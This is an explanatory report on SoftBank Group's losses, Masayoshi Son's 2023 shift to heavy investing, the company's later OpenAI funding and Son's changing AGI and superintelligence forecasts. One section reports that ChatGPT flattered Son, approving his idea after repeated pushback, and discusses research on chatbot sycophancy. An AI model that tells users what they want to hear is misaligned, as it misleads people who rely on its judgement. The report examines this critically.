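# Masayoshi Son in 2023: SoftBank's turn to offense and the forecast of AGI within ten years

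## SoftBank's losses and its defensive stance before June 2023

Masayoshi Son is the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a Tokyo company that invests in technology businesses around the world. SoftBank had just reported its second annual net loss in a row when Son spoke to shareholders in June 2023, after seven months out of public view. He told them the company would soon stop building up cash and start investing heavily again, because he expected artificial intelligence to overtake human intelligence within ten years. That October, he forecast artificial general intelligence within ten years and superintelligence within about twenty.

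Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do, though there is no agreed test for it. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. The singularity is a less precise term for a point after which machines improve so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer the result. Son uses the term more narrowly. SoftBank Group's *Message from Our CEO* (2023) describes it as the moment when AI surpasses the collective intelligence of humans. Son also has his own numerical definitions of AGI and ASI.

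Son made his name with early stakes in internet companies. According to Shin (2023), in *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears*, a very large investment in Yahoo in 1995 briefly made him the richest man in the world. In 2000, he backed the Chinese online retailer Alibaba before it had any revenue. In *Message from Our CFO*, SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto (2023), estimates that the company invested ¥7.4 billion in Alibaba and got back ¥9.7 trillion over 23 years, about 1,300 times as much. Son has also lost large sums, most famously on the office-rental company WeWork, an investment for which he apologized in June 2023.

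SoftBank Group makes money chiefly when its holdings rise in price. SoftBank Group (2023) describes itself as a strategic investment holding company, and its most important measure is net asset value, the worth of its stakes minus its debt. Every quarter it revalues most of those stakes and includes the gain or loss in its profit, even if it has sold nothing, so its results can swing sharply from one quarter to the next. In April to June 2022 the group lost ¥3.16 trillion. *SoftBank reports Q2 profit but announces more Vision Fund pain* (Takenaka, 2022) put its profit for the following three months at ¥3.03 trillion.

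News reports that "SoftBank" had lost trillions of yen were about SoftBank Group, not its subsidiary SoftBank Corp., which runs the group's telecoms business in Japan. The subsidiary has been listed separately in Tokyo since 2018 and has its own president, Junichi Miyakawa. SoftBank Corp., by contrast, earned ¥508.6 billion in the nine months to December 2022, according to its *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2022* (2023).

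### The Vision Funds

Most of the losses came from the Vision Funds, which buy stakes in technology companies, usually before they list on a stock exchange. Vision Fund 1 began in 2017 with commitments of roughly $100 billion. Outside investors supplied about half its money, Goto said at a results briefing (transcript in SoftBank Group, *2023 年 3 月期 第 2 四半期 決算説明会*, 2022). Vision Fund 2 followed in 2019. By March 2023, the two funds and a much smaller Latin American operation had invested in more than 470 companies.

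At its annual meeting on June 21, 2023, SoftBank Group showed shareholders a video of its results for the year to March 2023. The transcript, *第 43 回定時株主総会* (2023), gives an investment loss of ¥5.3 trillion in the fund business. Since inception, Vision Fund 1 had turned $89.6 billion into $101.0 billion, while Vision Fund 2's $50.2 billion had fallen to $31.9 billion.

The totals combine the funds' proceeds from sales with the estimated value of everything they still held, before deducting tax, expenses and the outside investors' share. According to the breakdown in Goto's message, Vision Fund 1's whole gain came from companies it had already sold, which had cost $24.0 billion and brought in $45.1 billion. Its remaining listed shares had cost $30.7 billion and were worth $20.6 billion. Its unlisted holdings, which included shares in Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank bought in 2016,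 were valued at close to their cost of $34.9 billion. Vision Fund 2 had sold very little. About $25.2 billion of its $31.9 billion total was the estimated value of unlisted holdings that had cost $40.5 billion.

By SoftBank Group's count, Vision Fund 2 spent $40.8 billion in the year to March 2022, just as central banks were beginning to raise interest rates and technology shares were sliding. Falling share prices directly reduced the value of the funds' listed stakes. They also lowered the value of unlisted stakes, because valuers often price a private company by looking at similar listed ones. Valuers also estimate the cash a company will earn in future and discount it to the present, so higher interest rates reduce the company's estimated value. For example, $100 due in five years is worth about $78 today at a discount rate of 5%, but only $62 at 10%. Weak business performance at some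 of the companies lowered valuations further. By September 2022 about two-thirds of the portfolio companies had lost value, up from a third in March.

Very little of the year's ¥5.3 trillion loss came from selling investments at a loss. Unrealized markdowns at the two main funds accounted for about ¥4.5 trillion, according to SoftBank Group's *Earnings Results for FY2022* (2023), while the stakes they sold produced a small net gain of ¥78 billion. Accounts of the same year also cite a loss of ¥4.3 trillion, which is the fund segment's result and is smaller mainly because other investors in the funds bore part of the losses. Unrealized losses can reverse if prices recover, but they can also understate the eventual loss, since an unlisted company's sale price is unknown until somebody buys it.

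### Selling, cutting and repaying

In May 2022, Son began talking about strengthening the company's defense. At SoftBank, "defense" means raising and holding cash and keeping debt low, while "offense" means investing heavily.

SoftBank first raised cash by selling assets, and the transcript of its May 2023 annual results briefing, *2023 年 3 月期 決算説明会* (SoftBank Group, 2023), presents speed as a principle of these sales. Goto argued at the briefing that time is the greatest risk in turning shares into cash, because the longer a sale takes, the more can go wrong. Most of the money came from SoftBank's Alibaba shares through prepaid forward contracts, under which SoftBank received cash at once and agreed to settle later with either shares or cash. These contracts brought in $35.5 billion during the year, out of about $39 billion from all asset sales and asset-backed financing. SoftBank then settled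 many of the contracts early by handing over shares, which reduced its stake in Alibaba from 24.4% to 13.7%. By May 2023 it had committed nearly all of the remaining shares to similar arrangements. It also sold $2.4 billion of shares in the American phone company T-Mobile, and the Vision Funds sold their entire holdings in ten companies, including Uber.

The Vision Funds invested $3.1 billion in the year to March 2023, down from $44.3 billion the year before, and the unit planned to cut more than 30% of its staff. Goto told the May briefing that this restraint in investing had done far more for the company than raising money had. By his own figures, the two were closer than that. SoftBank spent at least ¥4.5 trillion less on investments than in the previous year, and it raised ¥5.7 trillion.

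SoftBank used the proceeds to reduce its debt by ¥2.4 trillion, repaying bank loans and buying back bonds. It also spent ¥1.1 trillion buying back its own shares, despite its defensive stance. Goto concedes that it is prudent to hold back on buybacks in such a market, but presents these as the completion of programs that the board had already approved.

SoftBank judges its financial position by its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is its adjusted net debt divided by the value of its investments. Its policy is to keep LTV below 25% in normal times and never to exceed 35%. In March 2023 net debt was ¥1.7 trillion and the investments were worth ¥15.9 trillion, for an LTV of 11%, down from 20.4% a year earlier.

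That figure is low partly because the calculation leaves out the debts of businesses that finance themselves, including SoftBank Corp., Arm and the Vision Funds. It also leaves out borrowing secured on particular assets, along with the value of those assets needed to settle it. SoftBank's net asset value dropped from ¥18.5 trillion to ¥14.1 trillion while its LTV was improving, so the lower ratio didn't mean that the company was getting richer.

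The 11% ratio does show that SoftBank had room to borrow. On its March 2023 figures, it could have borrowed about ¥3 trillion and spent it all on new holdings before reaching its 25% limit. Goto had been half-apologetic about the low ratio in November 2022, when it was 15%. According to SoftBank Group's transcript, he said that such a low level might look like a failure to do the job in a period of active investment.

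### A huge loss and a pile of cash

For the year to March 2023, SoftBank reported a net loss of ¥970.1 billion, nearly $7 billion. It ended the year with ¥5.1 trillion of liquidity, and Goto said he could hardly remember the figure passing ¥5 trillion before. SoftBank could report both figures because a net loss is not necessarily a loss of cash.

SoftBank's fund business lost ¥5.3 trillion, while the parent's own investments gained ¥4.6 trillion. With smaller items included, the group's total investment loss was ¥835.1 billion. Interest cost another ¥555.9 billion, and the weak yen added ¥772.3 billion in losses by raising the yen cost of the group's dollar debts. Other items, including the ¥1.1 trillion of fund losses borne by other investors, partly offset these losses and left a pre-tax loss of ¥469.1 billion. Income tax and the profits due to minority shareholders in subsidiaries widened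 the loss to ¥970.1 billion.

The ¥4.6 trillion gain was also largely due to accounting. While SoftBank held more than 20% of Alibaba's votes, it treated Alibaba as an associate, a company over which it had significant influence, and did not carry the shares at their market price. When its holding fell below 20% in the summer of 2022, it had to restate its remaining shares at market price. The restatement added ¥4.0 trillion to profit, which explains most of the swing from a huge loss in one quarter to a huge profit in the next. Like the Vision Funds' earlier markdowns of their startups, it involved no cash.

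SoftBank began the year with ¥2.7 trillion in cash and short-term investments and raised another ¥5.7 trillion. It paid ¥2.4 trillion to lenders and bondholders and spent ¥1.1 trillion on its own shares and ¥0.4 trillion on new fund investments. After rounding and some minor items, that left ¥4.5 trillion. Undrawn credit committed by banks, roughly ¥0.65 trillion, brought the total to ¥5.1 trillion. The cash and short-term investments alone would have covered the ¥1.5 trillion of bonds falling due over the next two years about three times over.

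The defense therefore met its aims, but it used up much of SoftBank's stake in Alibaba, the best investment Son had ever made and one the company could not easily replace. Alibaba's share of the value of SoftBank's holdings fell from 43% to 5% in the three years to March 2023. Most of the cash for the next round of investments would come from selling that stake.

### Son leaves the stage

Son had presented the company's results himself for decades, often at length, but he stopped in November 2022. SoftBank Group announced in *(Update) Live Webcasts* (2022) that Goto would present the quarterly results on November 11 and Son would give only opening remarks.

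Those remarks were mostly about Arm. Son, then 65, recalled seeing a magazine photograph of a microchip when he was a 19-year-old student in the United States, and weeping at the thought that people had made something that might surpass their own intelligence. He said he had never wanted to part with Arm. He had agreed to sell it to the chipmaker Nvidia only because he feared what the pandemic would do to SoftBank, and he accepted the outcome when regulators' opposition helped to end the deal. Now he meant to immerse himself in Arm for at least the next few years while everything else stayed on the defensive. "I'm good at offense by nature," he said, in Takenaka's translation, adding that Goto was better suited to reporting on defense. He denied that he was ill or about to retire.

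Masahiko Ishino, an analyst at the Tokai Tokyo Research Institute whom Takenaka quoted, worried that investors would get a less thorough explanation of each investment, since Son still made the final decisions. His concern was fair because Son was stepping back from questions when the funds' results most needed explaining, though it was also sensible for him to focus on Arm as it prepared for a stock-market listing. Son gave a broader reason in his 2023 annual message to shareholders, writing that he had handed over the earnings calls to free his creativity and plan for the future. He also traced his change of heart to a bout of despair that autumn.

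The same November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text. It reached 100 million users in two months. Son stayed out of public view during this time. In February 2023 he missed an earnings call for the first time on record (The Japan Times, 2023), and Goto addressed the investors without him.

At the annual results in May, Goto signaled a possible change. He asked whether SoftBank could replace the first two letters of "DEFENCE" with "OF", making it "OFFENCE". His reason was technology, above all how quickly generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had spread in a few months. The markets had picked up a little since December, but he said that three better months were no reason to resume investing while the war in Ukraine and the tensions over China remained unresolved. SoftBank would keep its financial limits unchanged, he said, and look for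 investments within them.

Son had promised in November that he would still attend shareholder meetings, and on June 20, 2023, he appeared at the annual meeting of SoftBank Corp. Bloomberg Law's *Son Says Losing AI Bets Will Drive SoftBank to Win Big* (2023) called it his first public appearance in seven months. SoftBank Group held its own meeting the next morning.

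## The June 2023 shareholder meetings: despair, ChatGPT and the turn to offense

Son broke his silence at SoftBank Corp.'s June 20 meeting because a shareholder watching online asked to hear from him. He was there as the company's founder and a director, and Miyakawa, the president, had answered nearly all the questions until then. In the official transcript, SoftBank Corp.'s *第37回定時株主総会* (2023), Son calls himself a heavy user of ChatGPT who brainstorms with it many times a day, and says he is in touch with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, almost daily, by chat or in person.

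Son knew ChatGPT better than his colleagues did. When Miyakawa guessed that it had been trained on data up to the previous autumn, Son corrected him and said the cutoff was September 2021. He advised shareholders to use a search engine for recent facts and ChatGPT for reasoning.

The line Bloomberg Law quoted from that day, "We will rule the world in the end," appears in the transcript, in Son's answer about spending on AI equipment. The Japanese is *saigo ni tenka o toru*. *Tenka* literally means "all under heaven," and the phrase once described warlords fighting to control Japan. In business it usually means coming out on top, so the English is defensible but sounds grander than the original. Son was explaining that SoftBank Corp. would make investments that paid off within a year or two, while SoftBank Group could afford to run losses for longer. Gordon (2023), in *'I am chatting with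 ChatGPT every day'*, put "rule the world" in the headline and left out that explanation.

Miyakawa said the parent company supplies the money and SoftBank Corp. gets the business. SoftBank Corp. was spending a little over ¥10 billion on computers to develop its own generative AI. Son said the parent's AI investments totaled trillions of yen.

### The tears of October 2022

Son chaired SoftBank Group's own meeting the next morning. According to the company's transcript, he opened his presentation by saying that from about October 2022 he had been wondering how many years he had left as a businessman and what his career had amounted to. His career felt empty, and he wept for several days, asking himself whether he could let it end at this level. He decided that he no longer wanted to work out of duty and that he had always really wanted to be an architect of humanity's future. He said he would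 be happy in that role even if he died with the drawing half finished.

SoftBank's losses might explain this gloom, since the Vision Funds' investments had been falling in value for most of 2022. Son had also invested his own money alongside the funds and in SB Northstar, a SoftBank vehicle that bought listed shares. One shareholder asked about his growing debt to the company from these investments. Son replied that the investments ran for about 12 years, that he expected them to recover and that his personal wealth exceeded what he owed.

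Son said some people seemed to think he was hiding because of the huge losses, but he had been very busy and enjoying himself. Later, a shareholder asked whether SoftBank could still become one of the world's ten most valuable companies by 2040. In his answer, Son returned to the subject of his tears. He said he had wept because he was moved by ideas that were starting to take shape and felt impatient about the time he had left, not out of chagrin. He compared himself to Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, who was still thinking about the next iPhone in the last week of his life.

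In the first account, Son cried because his career felt empty, and in the second, because he was excited and short of time. These could both be true of a crisis that lasted several days, and both have more to do with age than with money. But his funds had just lost trillions of yen, which gave him another reason to ask whether his career had been good enough. The only evidence is what Son chose to tell shareholders eight months later, and it can't rule out the losses as a cause.

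He was also calmer about some losses than others. Asked whether management took responsibility for the funds' poor results, he said that swings of ¥2 trillion or ¥3 trillion were within the margin of error, and admitted that this was improper to tell shareholders. Two questions later, when somebody raised WeWork, he said that his chest hurt. He had fallen for the company on his first visit and ignored repeated warnings from his own executives and staff. He had also egged on its founder, Adam Neumann, and considered himself more to blame than Neumann was. He called the investment a stain on his life and apologized.

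Son cried in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. The headline on Shin's article is therefore wrong to attribute his tears to ChatGPT. The article itself gives the correct month and blames an unfulfilling career.

### Arguing with ChatGPT until it agrees

Son used ChatGPT as a sparring partner, and he told shareholders that one session ended at around four in the morning. He had proposed an idea on a difficult subject, and ChatGPT replied that it was unrealistic and would need an almost impossible amount of computing power. Annoyed, he suggested a way around the problem. ChatGPT called that a wonderful idea but raised another difficulty, which he also answered. After more than ten rounds, it called the idea wonderful and feasible, and he laughed that he had beaten GPT. Shin's article says he repeated the exchange "several dozen times," but the Japanese, *jūsūkai*, means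 somewhere between 11 and 19.

The objections were probably the useful part. A chatbot that lists what might go wrong with a plan can save its user a lot of time. Son may have found good answers to the objections, but he didn't say what the idea was, so nobody else can check whether he did.

The praise at the end is much weaker evidence, partly because Son decided when to stop and could keep arguing until the chatbot approved. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving a bad idea in each round. If the rounds are independent, the chance that it will do so at least once in 15 rounds is 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 79%.

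Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, gives a second reason for doubt. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that language models were more likely to side with a user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up in conversation than when they judged both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning swayed them more, even when its conclusion was wrong. Son's nighttime debate was a long series of detailed follow-ups. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did, and that users rated the flattering answers as better. Most of this work concerns newer models than the one Son was using. Son could have tested his idea more fairly by starting a new conversation, presenting the proposal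 and the objections as somebody else's, and asking which side was right.

Son said he used ChatGPT every day to discuss management decisions and wanted his employees to use it too. SoftBank had just run a staff contest for ideas about generative AI, with ¥25 million in prizes, and received 52,000 entries in ten days. He wondered aloud whether companies that banned the technology would be left behind.

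### 630 inventions

Son told shareholders that he had come up with 630 inventions in the eight months since October, or two to three a day. As a 19-year-old student he had managed about 250 in a year. He said he had then spent 45 years running companies with the left side of his brain and was now using the right side again. He would wake in the middle of the night, write in a notebook and send a photograph of the page to his office, where staff worked in three shifts and replied within five minutes. Five patent firms were preparing the applications. He had left the procedural side of running SoftBank to Goto, which he admitted was utterly irresponsible for a chief executive.

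Son said most of the inventions were probably duds, though a few had astonished even him. He counts an idea as an invention once he can picture something that doesn't yet exist and explain in theory how to build it. It needs no prototype or patent, so 630 is a count of ideas. He planned to keep some of them secret rather than file patent applications that competitors could read. When a shareholder asked whether ¥5 trillion would be enough to carry out even one, Son said it would cover several, with Arm as the key, but he didn't name any.

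### What offense meant in June 2023

Son said only that the time for a counteroffensive was approaching. SoftBank translates the Japanese term he used, *hanten kōsei*, as a shift to offense. He said that SoftBank had almost no cash three years earlier and now had more than ¥5 trillion, so its defense had worked. He wanted to spend the money because he believed AI would overtake human intelligence within ten years.

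Arm was at the center of the plan. After buying it, SoftBank had doubled the number of engineers before trying to raise sales, and some critics said Son had wasted his money. By June 2023, customers had shipped 258 billion chips based on Arm's designs, and Son expected the total to reach a trillion. Shareholders elected Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, to SoftBank Group's board at the same meeting.

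Beyond Arm, Son committed to little. He gave no budget or timetable and named no company he wanted to buy. When a shareholder asked what he would do over the coming year to turn AI into profit, he said he would immerse himself in it. Another asked how he planned to work with OpenAI, given that Microsoft had already invested in it. Son praised Altman warmly and talked about regulation, but did not say how they would work together.

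He was more specific about the companies SoftBank already owned. Of roughly 500, he expected 50 to 100 to grow to five or ten times their cost, which he said would recover the whole investment, and a handful to do better. His claim holds for only part of that range. If SoftBank had put the same amount into each company, 100 winners at five times their cost would return exactly what it had spent on all 500, but 50 would return only half. He also made the usual venture capitalist's argument that one or two big successes can pay for hundreds of failures.

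### From Arm to OpenAI

SoftBank's first new deals were small by its standards. In July 2023, for example, Vision Fund 2 led a $65 million investment in Tractable, a British company whose software assesses car damage from photographs. Arm's listing that September brought SoftBank about $4.9 billion for roughly a tenth of the company and gave the remaining 90% a daily market price.

SoftBank's offense became much larger and much more concentrated once it began investing in OpenAI in September 2024. In March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that on to other investors, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It finished paying its own share that December, as SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records. Two months later it promised another $30 billion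 in three installments, on terms set out in SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

| Date | SoftBank's investment in OpenAI | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2024, outside the two large commitments | $4.6 billion | |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | |
| December 2025 | $22.5 billion | about 11% |
| April 2026 | $10 billion | |
| July 2026 | $10 billion | |
| October 2026 | $10 billion | about 13% |
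| Total | $64.6 billion | |

The total is more than Vision Fund 2 had spent on all its companies by March 2023. In that sense, Son stopped waiting for one or two winners to emerge from 500 companies and picked one himself. On paper, the choice had paid off. The 2026 funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026), and SoftBank's 13% stake would be worth about $111 billion at that price. But the price came from a private funding round in which SoftBank was one of the main investors.

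In 2023 Son had planned to spend cash that SoftBank already held, but by 2026 he was borrowing. SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until longer-term money arrives. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the OpenAI investment as the loan's main purpose. The July installment of that investment came entirely from the loan.

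SoftBank sold $11.1 billion of bonds in September 2026 to fund the last installment of its OpenAI investment. Newtalk describes the sale as the largest ever of corporate high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrower riskier. KSL's *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push* lists rates of 8.625% to 9.75% on the dollar bonds and 7.125% to 8% on the euro bonds. At those rates SoftBank owes about $1 billion a year in interest, whatever happens to OpenAI's value. By November it had repaid the bridge borrowing for the investment and canceled the rest of that credit, according to the Chinese business site 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). That removed the risk of a large short-term loan falling due.

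### Is it a bubble?

The Next Web's *SoftBank's Son says calling AI a bubble is 'an insult'* (2026) reports that the credit-rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for SoftBank, warning that the OpenAI investment could make it harder for the company to raise cash. SoftBank said in February 2026 that its borrowing limits were unchanged. By June, Son was saying the company was in "total offence mode."

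At the annual meeting on June 24, 2026, Son said, "I think it's blasphemy against AI if you say it's a bubble," as quoted in AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). He also called such talk an insult to AI and argued that the technology was only beginning. Earlier that month he had told CNBC that the AI revolution was probably 50 times bigger than the dot-com boom.

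Investors can pay too much for AI, and so create a bubble, even if Son is right about the technology and it is 50 times bigger than the internet. The internet changed the world as he had predicted, but SoftBank's shares fell by roughly 90% within a year of their peak in February 2000. His record is a better defense, because he held on to Alibaba through that crash and made back his investment many times over. But that stake cost ¥7.4 billion, and he could afford to wait. SoftBank has put more than a thousand times as much into OpenAI and has borrowed heavily to do it.

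SoftBank's shareholders seemed unconvinced. Son complained at the meeting that the stock market valued the company at about ¥37 trillion when its assets were worth some ¥74 trillion. He compared SoftBank to a goose that lays golden eggs and asked how much longer he would have to argue before the goose was properly valued, AsiaOne reports. Three years earlier, he had told shareholders that share prices now seemed trivial to him.

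Part of that gap may reflect doubt about what OpenAI is worth. OpenAI had filed for a stock-market listing by June 2026, according to The Next Web, and a listing would let outside investors set the price.

SoftBank's next results were poor, mostly for other reasons. It lost ¥1.1 trillion in July to September 2026, after a ¥2.5 trillion profit a year earlier, according to Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026). China had also just blocked its $5.4 billion purchase of the robot maker ABB Robotics. SoftBank lost ¥768 billion in the half year from April, and Jiji Press's *SoftBank Group Logs 768-B.-Yen Net Loss for April-Sept* (2026) attributes ¥597.2 billion in losses to a change of plan over power equipment for data centers in the United States. Those losses were a result of the turn to offense, and came from building for AI rather than owning shares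 in it.

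## The forecast of AGI in ten years and superintelligence in twenty

Son has justified this spending with a forecast he gave shareholders in June 2023 and made more precise that October. In June, he said AI would overtake people within ten years and keep improving. According to SoftBank Group's transcript, he expected it to reach at least 10,000 times the combined wisdom of all humanity "within a few decades," by the time his listeners' children or grandchildren were their age. He described machines that would design their own robots, some with a hundred legs, and robots that would build more robots.

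On October 4, Son gave a keynote at SoftBank World, a conference for SoftBank's business customers. He asked who knew what AGI was, and hardly anyone raised a hand. The fullest account of the speech is *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）*, a handout on entrepreneurs published by Kita City, a Tokyo ward. It reports that Son defined AGI as ten times the sum of human wisdom and said it would arrive within ten years, changing every industry, education and people's outlook on life. He said ASI, at 10,000 times that sum, would follow ten years later. AP's *SoftBank's Son says AI will surpass human intelligence in a decade* also quotes him as saying that AGI would surpass "the total intelligence of humankind by 10 times in 10 years."

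Reuters (2023) called this the first time Son had given a timeline for AGI, but he had given shareholders the same ten-year forecast in June. *Softbank CEO Son says AGI will arrive within the next ten years* (Griffin, 2023) mentions an even earlier forecast that superintelligence would arrive in about 2047.

Some English reports give 2030 as the date for AGI. Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) says AI will become ten times as intelligent as humanity "by 2030," just after putting AGI less than ten years away. The date probably comes from the Wall Street Journal. PYMNTS's *SoftBank CEO* cites the Journal for the phrase "by the end of the decade," along with the same examples of self-driving vehicles and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Someone seems to have changed "within a decade" to "by the end of the decade," which makes the deadline about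 three years earlier. The Kita City, AP and Reuters accounts all give ten years, as does SoftBank's own description of the keynote in its explainer from that December, *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI*. Son's deadlines were therefore 2033 for AGI and 2043 for ASI.

### Ten times what?

Son uses the sum of human intelligence as his unit, but he has never explained how to measure it. Adding up eight billion IQ scores would produce a meaningless number because the scores only rank people against one another. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. People's knowledge also overlaps, so a thousand people who have learned the same facts know no more than one of them does.

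If the intelligence of an average person counts as one unit, humanity has eight billion units. Taken literally, Son's forecast would then require an AGI with the intelligence of 80 billion people and an ASI with that of 80 trillion.

Going from AGI to ASI means a thousandfold gain in ten years, or about one doubling a year, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.

AI would have to improve far faster in the decade before AGI than in the decade after it. If AI in 2023 already matched the intelligence of one average person, its intelligence would have to double about 36 times, or once every 3.3 months, to match 80 billion people by 2033. Progress would then slow sharply just after AI overtook humanity, although Son expects AI to be improving itself by that stage. The growth rate would be the same in both decades only if AI had already matched 80 million people in 2023. Son seems to have chosen round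 numbers to convey an enormous gap rather than calculated them.

### Son's reasons

Son gave most of his reasons in June. He said that computers had started as calculators, and that later ones could store information and then search it. In his account, ChatGPT had made them able to reason, and next they would be able to create. As evidence, he described asking ChatGPT for the ending of the manga *Astro Boy* and then for a sequel, which it wrote on the spot and kept extending. He had also asked AI for a robot bullfight in the style of Picasso. Son argued that because Picasso never painted one, the machine was creating something and not just retrieving it.

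This history is a decent reply to people who think computers will never do some kinds of mental work, but it doesn't show how soon AGI will arrive, since it would fit a forecast of five years or fifty.

Son pointed to a trend in AI exam results. He said that GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was not good enough to get into a university. A few months later, GPT-4 passed the American bar exam with a score in the top 10% and answered 87% of the questions correctly on a medical licensing exam. He expected AI to reach the top 1% in every subject soon and to rank first in all of them within a few years.

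Coming first in every exam would be good evidence that a machine had reached AGI in the usual sense. But exam scores have a maximum, so they could not show that a machine was ten times as intelligent as everybody combined. Son needed another argument to get from a machine that matches the best human to one 10,000 times as intelligent as humanity, and he based it on computer chips.

### The Arm roadmap

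Son told shareholders that he had worked out the 10,000-fold figure from Arm's roadmap for future chips, but he didn't show the calculation. He said chips should reach that figure if Arm's design abilities kept improving.

A 10,000-fold gain takes about 13.3 doublings. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would need nearly 27 years, and chips that doubled every 18 months would need 20. Companies can also buy more chips, so total computing power can grow faster than the performance of each chip. "Within a few decades" was therefore quite a reasonable forecast about computing.

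But this would make computers 10,000 times as powerful as those of 2023. They would be 10,000 times as intelligent as humanity only if the computers of 2023 already matched all of humanity, and Son himself thought AI might need another ten years to overtake people.

Intelligence also doesn't grow in proportion to computing. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) measured how well models predict text as the computing used to train them grows, and found that the error falls roughly as computing to the power of −0.05. By that formula, 10,000 times as much computing leaves about 63% of the original error (10,000<sup>−0.05</sup>). The 37% reduction may bring impressive new abilities, and better training methods can lower the error further, but nobody has a formula that converts computing into multiples of human intelligence.

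Son also had a financial interest in the argument. SoftBank still held about 90% of Arm when he said in his October keynote that Arm would be at the core of the AI revolution. Anyone who believed him had a reason to pay more for the shares. He was still making the case in June 2026, when he reminded shareholders of the 90% stake and said that "Arm will be the winner," as quoted in Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*. Arm's own chief executive, Rene Haas, was much more cautious at the 2023 conference, saying only that he thought AGI would come in his lifetime, according to Reuters.

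Arm was not the main driver of AI's progress over the next three years either. In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) credits GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, with a major role in the first phase of recent AI. He also makes a new argument for Arm, that CPUs, the general-purpose processors it is known for, will become central as AI agents take on longer tasks, which may well happen.

In June 2023, Son expected a trillion Arm chips in things like thermometers, traffic lights and light bulbs to feed data to the superintelligence in real time. This "internet of things" had already been his reason for buying Arm in 2016. Reuters noted that his predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true, while those about the internet of things had not.

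### Learning machines and goldfish

Son also argued that people can build something more intelligent than themselves. Skeptics had told him that AI only does what humans program it to do. He replied that nobody had programmed GPT's answers, because it had learned from data and was now drawing its own inferences. He made the same point in October, adding that AI already beat people at chess and the Japanese board game shogi.

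Son was right that being made by humans sets no limit on a machine's ability. Chess programmers, for example, usually can't beat their own programs. But he overstated how independent the models were, since people still wrote the training software and chose the data. And the absence of this one limit isn't enough to predict how far AI will get by 2033.

Son opened the October speech with a picture of a goldfish and asked whether anyone could teach it the letters "abc." He said that intelligence depends on hardware (neurons in an animal, chips in a computer) and on learning. A goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person, he said, so ASI would be as far above people as people are above goldfish. A tenfold gap would be more like the one between people and monkeys.

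Neuron counts are a poor measure of intelligence, even for animals. An African elephant, for example, has about three times as many neurons as a person. Son also described learning as half of the explanation for intelligence, but he left it out when he calculated the gap.

Son compared one goldfish with one person, but he had defined ASI as 10,000 times as intelligent as all of humanity. Taken literally, that definition makes ASI 80 trillion times as intelligent as one person, so the goldfish comparison understates the gap by a factor of eight billion. The comparison works only if ASI is 10,000 times as intelligent as a single person, which is how journalists reported his definition the following year.

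Son also used the goldfish comparison to warn Japanese companies. "Do you want to be a goldfish?" he asked, meaning that people who refused to use AI would fall far behind those who did. This business advice doesn't depend on the 10,000-fold figure.

### How the dates and definitions moved

Son brought his dates forward several times after 2023. The years below count from when he spoke.

| When Son spoke | AGI | Superintelligence |
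|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | | About 2047 |
| June 2023 | AI overtakes humans by 2033 | At least 10,000 times the sum of humanity, within a few decades |
| October 2023 | 10 times the sum of humanity, by 2033 | 10,000 times the sum of humanity, by 2043 |
| June 2024 | 1 to 10 times human intelligence, in 2027–2029 | 10,000 times human intelligence, by 2034 |
| June 2026, in an interview | | "Exponentially smarter than all of us," by 2028 |
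| June 2026, in his annual message | | Far beyond human intelligence and "guided by wisdom," in his seventies (2027–2037) |

Between October 2023 and June 2024, Son brought his forecast date for AGI forward by at least four years. Verdict reports that he said AGI was coming earlier than he had anticipated, but he had also made his definition much easier to meet. He had previously defined AGI as ten times as smart as all humans combined. Quartz gives his new definition as one to ten times as smart as humans. Taken literally, even the top of that range is eight billion times lower than the old threshold.

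The definition of superintelligence also became less demanding. Fortune (2024) describes it as 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person. This is a lower threshold than Son's 2023 definition of AGI, which it would match only if that person were as intelligent as eight million average people.

These are journalists' summaries of a speech in Japanese, so some of the change may come from their wording. But Son also changed his description of what AGI would do. In October 2023, he said it would transform every industry and the way people live. Eight months later, he said that if AGI turned out not to be much smarter than people, "then we don't need to change the way of living," and he now expected the great changes to come from ASI.

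In June 2025, Son said he wanted SoftBank to become the biggest provider of platforms for ASI within ten years. He was setting a target for the company, not predicting when ASI would arrive. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider* (2025) still defines ASI as technology that surpasses human capabilities by a factor of 10,000.

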